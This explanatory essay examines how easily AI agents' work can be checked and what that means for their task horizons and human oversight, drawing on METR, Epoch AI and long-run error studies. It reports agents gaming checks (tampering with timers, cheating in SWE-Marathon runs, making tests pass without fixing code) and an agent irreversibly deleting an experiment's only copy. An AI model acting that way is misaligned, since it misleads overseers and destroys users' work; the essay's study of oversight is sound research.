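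A producer can also make checking easier by supplying evidence with the answer. Suppose the task is to name a number that is the product of two primes, and the AI answers 8,633. A reviewer who divides by each prime in turn will find the first factor on the 24th attempt. If the AI adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, she needs only one multiplication and a quick check that both factors are prime. She doesn't need to trust the AI, because she checks the factors herself.

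The counterexample refutes the general claim, but it gives little information about work that a reviewer can send back. However, an AI can act like an adversary without intending to deceive anyone. If training rewards whatever passes a check, it will also reward ways around the check, such as tampering with the program that times the code.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that its author's main disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano may be over how easy work is to check. The claim that checking takes less effort than doing (r < 1 in the reading model) is easily confused with the claim that checking takes little enough effort for the available reviewers to do it (rt ≤ B). With r = 0.25, reading is four times as fast as doing the work, but a 400-hour project still takes 100 hours to read. People planning oversight need the second claim to be true, and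 evidence for the first doesn't establish it.

### Whether checkability belongs to the task

In August 2026 a researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, argued that when a task looks unverifiable, this may reflect current models as much as the task itself. The researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, spanning about three years of progress, to reproduce an experiment on AI debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei published in 2018. In that experiment, a small neural network sees only six pixels of an image and judges which handwritten digit it shows. Two players choose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met, with three attempts per model.

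The number of requirements met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onward, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass-or-fail score would suggest that the ability appeared suddenly. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task, GPT-4 Turbo filled in the hardest parts with placeholders, and o1 built a real version of the game on one of its three attempts. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded. The researcher concluded that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with automatic rewards, because all the attempts were too poor for a check to tell better ones from worse ones. Once the models improved, the same 14 requirements were enough to tell them apart.

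This is good evidence that a pass-or-fail score can hide progress, though it comes from one coding task with a published experiment to compare against. Research ideas usually have no such list of requirements, and the researcher only suggests that similar progress may be hidden there.

As the models improved, the task became easier to use for training, but the remaining mistakes became harder for a reviewer to see. A reviewer in 2023 could easily have rejected GPT-3's code. The attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained mistakes such as a missing minus sign on the lying player's turns, which turned the contest into a cooperative game.

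Checkability also depends on which methods the reviewer knows. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers and found that some tasks, including sudoku, were easier to check relative to how hard they were to solve. It contrasts these with matrix multiplication, for which it identifies no shortcut for checking the product, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published one in the 1970s. To check whether AB = C, the reviewer multiplies both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications and this check takes three million. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so after ten rounds with new random vectors, the chance of missing it is below one in a thousand.

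New tools can have the same effect across many tasks. Cunningham predicts that documents will soon come with checklists showing that several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. If those verdicts prove reliable, some work that people now have to read will become easy to check. A checkability rating should therefore include who is checking, with what tools, and in what year.

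Some of the difficulty of checking work comes from the task itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same work can be perfectly accurate. If 70% of qualified readers would accept a legal brief and 30% would reject it, any single verdict contradicts at least 30% of them. Disagreement of this size is common in professional work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare work from their own occupations, two experts agreed on which piece was better only 71% of the time.

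## Software: one subject, very different tasks

Comparing software tasks that are easy to check with ones that are hard to check shows how much checkability matters within one subject. If subject area were the better predictor, an AI that can do one software task could usually do another of the same length.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave estimates in April 2026 that suggest the opposite. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), he compared two other kinds of work with METR's tasks. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimated a 50% horizon about 20 times METR's figure, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thought the horizon was a half to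 a third as long as METR's.

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, turns these ratios into rough working times:

| Kind of task | Compared with METR's tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap-to-check software, few new ideas | About 20 times longer | 240 hours, or six working weeks |
| METR's tasks | Same | 12 hours |
| Random internal tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 hours |

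Greenblatt's own range for the cheap-to-check tasks is wider, from a month to several years. He assumes the AI can spend about as much as people would cost to do the work.

The longest horizon in the table is 40 to 60 times the shortest. At the rate METR measured from 2023 onward, doubling every 131 days, horizons take about two years to grow that much. A manager who saw an AI finish a six-week project and expected it to do equally long jobs elsewhere in the company could be two years too early.

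The comparison doesn't hold the subject perfectly fixed, because AI companies' internal work includes research as well as engineering. Greenblatt also gives a closer pair of examples, both optimisation jobs that the same engineer might do. An AI that writes a faster version of a model's architecture can check that version at small scale against a slow one that engineers already trust. But an AI that speeds up a full-size training run needs an expensive experiment for each check.

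An AI can also have a long 50% horizon but a short one at higher reliability. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easy-to-check tasks would reach years or decades, but the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. On the logistic curve with β = 0.6, a 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) would come with a 90% horizon of about four weeks. If the gap is as large as he expected, length predicts success less well on these tasks than on METR's, and success depends more on the particular task. A manager who knows that a job is software, easy to check and a month long would still have little idea whether the AI will succeed.

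### What the AI did in the trials

Greenblatt based his estimates partly on his own trials. He wrote a program to coordinate AI agents and set it to work on two software projects that he thought would each take 3 to 30 person-years. He judged that the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, it beat or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but its version had bugs and missing features. In the other, the result looked impressive but seemed mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The code quality was low.

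Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents and reused some of it for other tasks. He also had to remind them which metrics mattered, tell them to keep going and get them to tidy their code.

He also asked the AI to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. The results were easy to check here too, but the AI made only a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. It mostly made small adjustments instead of finding better ideas, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

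These figures are all one researcher's judgments, and he did not disclose what the tasks were, so nobody else can repeat the trials. He also built the system whose work he assessed. By his own estimates, neither software project was close to complete. Even 12 months of progress on a three-year project is only a third of it, and three months on a 30-year project is less than 1%. A time horizon is based on completed tasks, so these projects can't establish one. They are better evidence that agents can keep making useful progress on a very large task when they can measure that progress.

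*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, provides public evidence of similar abilities. An AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and try its own version on a set of tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because the benchmark requires a perfect score.

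The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training. Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed at some they seemed to remember, but it could not rule out that memory helped. A METR employee, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, wrote that MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of METR's usual tasks than METR wanted, and that models seemed to have partly outgrown it before it was finished.

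A good check doesn't make every long task achievable. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best MirrorCode score at 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 very long tasks in software and related fields, each with several layers of automated checks. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, and agents tried to cheat in 13.8% of runs. Attempts used an average of 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. MirrorCode's leaderboard allows 10 billion per attempt, so agents might do better on SWE-Marathon if allowed more tokens.

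### Why a cheap check helps twice

Greenblatt thinks a check that is easy to run helps an AI both in training and while it works. During training, AI companies can reward a model when its work passes and compare versions of the model by their scores. The trained model can then write a set of tests, run its program, fix what failed and try again. A bad decision usually doesn't ruin the project, because a later test exposes the problem. Several agents can also write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't mislead the whole project.

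In Ord's constant-hazard model, the horizon would become 20 times as long if tests let the agent repair 95% of the mistakes that would otherwise have been fatal. Repairing 97.5% would double that, and repairing 98.75% would double it again. Each doubling needs a smaller improvement than the last, which is similar to Greenblatt's reason for thinking that horizons on these tasks now grow faster than exponentially. But if the tests can't reveal 5% of the fatal mistakes, the horizon can never become more than 20 times as long, however good the agent is at repairs.

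Some tasks have a check that is available in training but not while the AI works. Greenblatt therefore ranks tasks in three tiers, starting with those where he thinks AI does best:

1. Tasks whose results the AI can cheaply check for itself.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but the AI can't easily check itself.
3. Tasks that are harder to check at all.

Speeding up a function that can be checked with a test suite belongs in the top tier. A mathematics problem belongs in the middle tier if the developer has the answer key but the AI can't easily test its answer. Choosing a system's architecture belongs in the bottom tier. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more from the top tier to the middle than from the middle to the bottom. If so, letting an AI check its work as it goes matters more than training it against the check, and a company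 could lengthen an AI's horizon on some tasks just by giving it a good test.

But once the AI has used a test to guide its work, a reviewer learns little by running the same test again. Suppose an AI writes 100 programs and gets 50 right first time, and the tests can catch 40 of the 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who rejects every failure accepts 60 programs, of which 10, or 17%, are wrong. If the AI sees the tests first and properly repairs the 40 failures, all 100 programs pass and only 10% are wrong. If it properly repairs only 30 and makes the other 10 pass without fixing them, 20% are wrong, so the accepted work is less reliable than if the AI had not seen the tests.

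MirrorCode guards against this by hiding an average of 34% of its tests from the AI. Epoch AI explains that an agent with access to every test could simply store the right output for each one. A company can do the same by holding back some tests for the final review, as long as it doesn't repeatedly send the results back to the AI.

Greenblatt separates the need for new ideas from checkability. His AI research task was easy to check, but the AI made at most about a tenth as much progress on it as on the software projects. An agent can learn from a test whether an idea worked, but it still has to think of the idea. He expects similar difficulty with software that relies heavily on algorithms or has to coordinate many processes at once, because such software is hard to build through a series of small improvements.

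Two software tasks of equal length and checkability can therefore have very different success rates. This is a problem for the strong form of the rival view, which relies only on length, checkability and error subtlety. The need for new ideas is also a property of the task. But if some fields need new ideas more often than others, subject area would still help predict errors after a forecaster accounted for those three features.

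### One long task or many short ones

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that these tasks may look long only because they consist of many short ones. The commenter suggested asking how short each person's turn could be if an unlimited supply of people worked on the project one after another. To help rebuild a program, a newcomer could pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix the problem and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Each turn might take only a few days, even if one person would need a year to do it all. Looking for security flaws is also easy to divide, because different people can search in different places.

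METR requires each task to be one coherent piece of work, which already excludes the simplest cases. Gotree is harder to classify. It has more than 40 commands, so 2 to 17 weeks of work comes to roughly 2 to 17 hours per command. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model that rebuilt Gotree, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. If each command were a separate job, the AI might not need a much longer horizon to do them all, because the tests would let it retry any that failed. But Epoch AI points out that the AI also has to design the structure of the whole program.

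Greenblatt broadly agreed with the objection and thought the horizon could well be only a few days when measured this way. But he wanted to limit the extra labour to perhaps 100 times what the task would normally take, since almost anything might be possible with unlimited help. He also argued that even a short horizon could have large effects, because an AI that can do a week's work at a time and pass it on to another copy of itself could finish a lot of valuable projects.

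To find out which explanation matters more, researchers could vary checkability and splitting separately, using tasks of the same total length:

| | Splits into short pieces | Parts depend on one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to check** | Rebuild a program with many separate commands, using tests | Change how a database stores records and update everything that uses it, using tests |
| **Expensive to check** | Write documentation for hundreds of functions | Choose the architecture of a new system |

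If easy checking produces the long horizons, AI should do well on both tasks in the top row. If splitting produces them, it should do well on both tasks in the left-hand column. If both are needed, it should do well only on the program with separate commands.

Researchers have built some of the materials for such a test. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes longer tasks by joining independent ones together. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, and every step after the first builds on the agent's own code. Researchers could also measure directly how well a project splits by having one programmer do all of it while a relay of programmers does the same project separately, with a new programmer taking over each day. If the relay needs only a little more labour, the project splits well.

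Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose another test, which compares success on a whole task with success on its parts. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from clean code. If doing them together adds no difficulty, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it manages only 10%, the whole task is harder than its parts would suggest. They measure the difference as

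horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success),

which is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, in this example. A task that is really just a series of short ones should have a residual near zero, or below zero if the agent can use later tests to correct earlier mistakes. A large positive residual shows that the parts are harder together, but researchers would need further experiments to find out why.

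The evidence so far suggests that agents do much worse when the parts of a task depend on each other. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents on a series of connected changes to the same code. Peng and colleagues report that agents scored about 80% or higher when they started each change from clean code, but the best score was 38% when they had to keep building on their own work. They also cite ChainSWE, a study of 304 bugs in which average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 36.5% when agents inherited their earlier changes. These results support the commenter's warning that success on tasks that split easily into separate parts may not carry over to other tasks. But both comparisons varied the code agents started from, not how easily they could check their work, so they don't show how much agents would benefit from better tests.

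How well a task splits into parts also affects how long it takes to review. If reading takes a quarter as long as doing the work, a 240-hour project takes 60 hours to read. Thirty reviewers could do that in two hours each if they could judge their parts separately. If the parts depend on one another, each reviewer would also have to understand much of the rest, and the total would be far more than 60 hours.

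### Code that passes its tests and fails review

An easy check can also measure less than the reviewer needs. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested this on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. Its code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

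METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and asked whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one did not perform its main function correctly.

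In one task, the agent had to write a function that shortens text without splitting emoji stored as several characters. Its code worked as well as the human version and passed the tests, but it repeated work that an existing function in the project could have done, and it lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The average repair time for the four attempts that passed was 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original tasks took on average. A reviewer who noticed the problems could still have saved time by using the agent.

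The sample was small. If half of all code that passed such tests were acceptable, METR would still have had a 6% chance of finding no acceptable code among four attempts. The reviewers were METR staff, not the developers who maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic agent that it had made little effort to improve.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which the reviewers were maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that scores solutions with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 of the problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

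Reviewers also reject good work, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests.

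The difference was also large when METR converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was judged by the tests and about eight minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These horizons are rough, because most of the problems are of similar length and METR used the benchmark's estimates of how long they take. But the model and the tasks were the same, so the whole difference comes from how METR defined success.

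The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, and others for being too verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Verbosity and unconventional style matter less in a script that someone will use once and delete. The same change can therefore take more work to check for one purpose than for another. Tests may cover everything the user needs from such a script, but in a library that people will maintain for ten years, someone also has to judge whether the next developer will be able to understand and change the code.

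METR does not claim that AI can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers' scores seemed to be improving more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak.

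The gap also varied within the study: it was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A manager who knew only that the work was software would not have predicted those differences. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so stricter reviewers may account for some of the variation.

On very large projects, people may have to rely on tests. If reading takes a quarter as long as doing the work, the 3 to 12 months' worth of code from Greenblatt's trials would take about 125 to 500 hours to read. Few teams would spend that long reading code for a project that took a person two hours to set up. He says he has since found ways to make the code quality mostly acceptable, though probably still very low in places, and someone would have to read the code to find them.

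## Why mistakes are harder to find in long runs

Each run leaves a record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and what happened after each action. A reviewer can search that record for the point where the work went wrong. In a long run, that point may be far back, followed by a lot of later work that the agent based on the mistake.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which AI agents planned a trip on a budget. At step 73, the lodging agent recorded one-night prices as the prices for a two-night stay. Later steps chose one of the places it had listed, added its price to the plan and checked the total. One check led the agents to correct the budget for food and activities, but not the lodging price. The final itinerary looked finished, and adding up its figures would not have revealed that it left out the cost of one night's lodging.

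Run length, the number of steps the agent took, can differ from task length. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, so a long run may be a sign that the agent was already struggling. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks need more steps. Researchers have responded by studying the individual steps.

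### How one wrong step leads to others

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in three fields. Agents worked at a Linux command line ("computer use" in the paper) in 1,851 runs, tried to fix real software problems in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Computer-use runs averaged 33 steps, software runs 28 and biology runs 10.

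A step counted as wrong if it changed something, was a bad decision given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. About 1,400 of the runs make up a public benchmark called TRAVERSE. These are the main results for the two larger fields:

| | Software | Computer use |
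|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a right one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs that solved the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs whose last step looked right | 70.7% | 87.6% |
| Failed runs with no single first mistake | 50% | 43% |
| First mistakes that the best AI judge located exactly | 26.8% | 32.3% |

A wrong step was therefore more than ten times as likely after another wrong step as after a right one. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to mistakes that cause further mistakes. An agent that misunderstands where a program stores its settings may edit and test the wrong file, then draw a wrong conclusion from the test.

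Wrong steps could also cluster without causing one another. Suppose that one run in ten is too hard for the agent, which gets half of its steps wrong in those runs and 1% wrong in all others. Even if no step affected any other, a wrong step would follow a right one 3.6% of the time and a wrong one 42.5% of the time, because most wrong steps come from the hard runs. Those figures are very close to the ones for software.

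Runs do seem to differ in this way. If every correct step in computer use had the same 5.3% chance of being followed by a wrong one, only about a quarter of 25-step runs would contain no wrong steps. Computer-use runs were typically about that long, but 55% of them contained none. Some of the clustering must therefore come from differences between runs, though we can't tell how much from the step counts alone.

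Other evidence from the study also suggests that mistakes spread. Two AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. According to the main judge, fresh mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Mistakes of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions, such as commands that the system rejected, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A reviewer who scans the record for error messages will therefore often find a consequence and miss its cause.

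When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72%, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

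An AI model did all the annotation in that study, so people need to confirm the percentages. If they are roughly right, about 63% of the failed runs contained a contradiction that a careful reader could have used to find the mistake. The evidence a reviewer needs is often in the record but is hard to find among everything else.

### A last step that looks right

In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was right when judged on its own. (A caption in the same paper gives 83.5%.) Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent because the run ends without any sign of what went wrong. For example, the agent may use a valid command to submit a file with the wrong contents.

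That percentage probably overstates the problem somewhat. About 43% of all failed runs had no single first mistake, because the failure built up over several weak decisions. If people marked every step of such a run as right, including the last, the run counts as silent by definition. Without those runs, the silent share would be about 41% in software and 78% in computer use. So in software, most failures that began with an identifiable mistake also ended on a visibly wrong step.

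An agent can also do damage during a run that passes its final check. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and the run still counted as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. Three quarters were irreversible, and more than half were on steps that the annotators had marked as right. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs, a small share, included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI judge did the audit. A reviewer who looked only at the results would have approved all of these runs.

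A mistake in the record of a run doesn't always reach the result. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage data analyses, including some that the agent should have halted. Experts read the final reports from 32 runs in which the agent handled such a case wrongly. In 17 reports, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the analysis had ruled out. In the other 15, it left out the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted. A reviewer who rejected every run with a mistake in its record would have discarded some usable reports.

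### Locating the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues tested whether AI could find the mistakes by giving six models the failed runs and asking each to name the step where the first mistake occurred. In software, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, naming the exact step in 26.8% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. In computer use, GPT-5.5 did best, at 32.3%.

Even when GPT-5.5 missed the exact step, its guess was often close enough to help a reviewer. The guess was within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of software runs. A reviewer who reads the seven steps around the guess, a quarter of an average run, has about a one in two chance of seeing the first mistake, compared with about one in four for seven steps chosen at random.

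The models did much better in science, where the failed runs averaged 12 steps. The best model located the first mistake in 24 of 38 runs (63.2%), and the researchers conclude that length rather than subject makes the task hard. But with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%. A lucky guess is also more likely when there are fewer steps. And the people who labelled the science runs could see suggestions from AI judges, which may have made their labels closer to the answers that models tend to give.

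The two larger fields don't fit the explanation either. The best judge did better on computer-use runs than on software runs, even though the computer-use runs were longer. Comparing short and long runs within one field would be more convincing. The paper states that errors were largest on the longest runs in every field, but it gives no figures and has only a placeholder for the chart.

For *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something, or had reason to check a decision the agent had made alone. AI models read each session up to that point and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. On average, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. Subject area can't explain the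 drop, because all of the sessions involved Python software, but the longer sessions may also have contained harder decisions. When the researchers gave the models a version of the record organised by activity, the rate in the longest third rose by 11 percentage points.

*LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods of locating the decisive mistake, all using the same model. The methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of runs in an older collection averaging 22 steps, and in 3% to 13% of the longer runs. Because the two collections also contain different kinds of task, the researchers warn against attributing the whole difference to length.

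Their results by field are at least as relevant to anyone who plans oversight by subject. Across five sources of tasks, the best existing method for locating mistakes had its lowest success rate in software, at 8%, and its highest in web browsing, at 26%. The researchers then built a method that compares each suspicious step with the instructions the agent had received earlier. On the same runs, its success rate was highest in software, at 38%, and reached 33% in web browsing. A planner who had ranked the fields by how hard their mistakes are to locate would have had to move software from hardest to easiest.

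People also disagree about where a run went wrong. When pairs of graduate students annotated the same *LongRCA Bench* run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators scored 0.54 for agreement on which steps were wrong, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two annotators in the TRAVERSE study agreed more, scoring 0.73 on the position of the first mistake. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore be cases where people would also disagree.

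Reviewers also can't rely on starting at the same part of every record. Wang and colleagues placed the typical first fault 18% of the way through the run. In TRAVERSE's failed runs, the first mistake came roughly 30% of the way through in computer use and 60% in software. In *LongRCA Bench*, it came about two thirds of the way through. These figures are rough because they compare median positions with median lengths, and the studies define the decisive mistake differently. But a reviewer who always read the opening fifth of the record would do much better on some collections than on others.

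Half of the failed software runs went wrong gradually, with no single first mistake to find. If the best judge locates the first mistake in 26.8% of the other half, it identifies the origin of only about 13% of all the failed software runs.

For many purposes it would be enough to know that a run failed, without knowing where. Rahman and colleagues found this easier for the models, and their figures for precision and recall make it possible to work out how much wrong work each model would let through:

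| Judge and field | Failed runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Wrong share before review | Wrong share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, software | 82% | 55% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 32% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, science | 79% | 11% | 37% | 12% |

In software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the failed runs, so its approval was almost no evidence that a run had succeeded. In computer use, GPT-5.5 caught nearly every failure, but it also flagged four in five of the good runs, which people would have had to recheck. The paper's headline scores don't show these problems. On the usual combined measure of precision and recall, the best judges scored 70% in software and 88% in computer use, but flagging every run would have scored 68% and 86%.

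### When the environment reveals the mistake

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 72% of software runs but 19% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback agents get. In software, a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake, and a passing test confirms the repair. At the command line, an agent may suspect a mistake but have no good way to check whether its repair worked.

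If that is correct, it supports the view that task features matter more than subject, because feedback is a form of checkability that the agent can use while it works. But subject and feedback changed together in this comparison, so the result fits either view. The first mistake in failed runs also typically came at step 14 in software and step 7 in computer use, and the computer-use tasks may have been harder. The subject labels are imprecise too, because the command-line tasks include software engineering along with data science, system administration and security. The researchers describe the contrast as directional, since it rests on smaller samples than their other findings.

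Within each field, agents recovered about equally often whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake. In software, their reasoning usually didn't acknowledge it. This fits poorly with the feedback explanation, because if test failures had helped these agents recover, they would probably have mentioned that something had gone wrong. Perhaps many first mistakes in software were less serious, and agents could succeed despite them.

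The agents may instead have corrected their mistakes without mentioning them. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. The agents often replaced a wrong value with the right one without calling the calculator again, and the automatic detector recorded no check. A count of acknowledged mistakes could miss similar silent corrections in software.

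In the same experiment, several models rechecked the calculator when doing school arithmetic, but none ever rechecked it on a chemistry task. It is hard to tell whether subject or feedback caused this difference, because the tasks differed in both. A model can work out arithmetic answers for itself, but the researchers chose the chemistry task because the model couldn't recompute what its tools returned.

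To separate the effect of feedback from that of the field, researchers could give agents the same software problems with and without a working test suite, and the same command-line tasks with and without a program that checks the result. If feedback explains the difference, the recovery rate in software should fall well below 72% without tests, and the rate at the command line should rise well above 19% with a checker. If the rates hardly change, something else about the two fields is responsible.

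### A small model trained to find mistakes

It may still be possible to locate mistakes in long runs, despite the poor results of large models. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a much smaller model with four billion parameters, on about 1,900 labelled runs from software and computer use. Its size makes it inexpensive enough to run on every attempt an agent makes.

The researchers had to design the model's reward carefully because most steps are right. If the reward were the average of the share of right steps the model leaves alone and the share of wrong steps it catches, a model that approved everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. The researchers multiplied the two rates instead, so approving everything scores zero. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether the model judged the run as a whole correctly, which gave it something to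 learn from before it could find individual mistakes.

The paper reports that Scout locates first mistakes more accurately than the large models, but it doesn't give the accuracy figures. It does give figures for a related use, in which an agent attempts a task several times and Scout picks the attempt most likely to be right. On Terminal-Bench, Scout's picks raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Scout's picks raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, only three problems more than the best large model's 77.4%.

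Scout also helped in science, which its training had not included, but only modestly (from 50.1% to 53.2%). This is some evidence that mistakes in different fields have enough in common for one checker to learn them, as the feature view predicts. But bioinformatics is closer to programming than law or history is, so the result gives little reason to expect Scout to work on a legal brief.

The detection rate on long runs isn't fixed, and a few thousand labelled runs may improve it more than a larger general model would, at least in fields where people can agree on the labels.

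### People who check the record

All the judges in these tests were models. Studies of people are much smaller and haven't compared short runs with long ones while keeping everything else the same, but they do show how people use a record.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

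Many participants found the full record too long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the type of summary mattered. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process. In the trip-planning example, a summary of the steps (find places to stay, choose one, add up the costs, check the total) would also have looked sensible.

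For the last study, the researchers built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight tasks had wrong answers.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
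| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but participants detected 54% of wrong answers with either display, according to counts implied by the published averages. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display, entirely because participants rejected fewer right answers. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which could make them less likely to look again. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were also often highly confident while missing defects in an agent's code.

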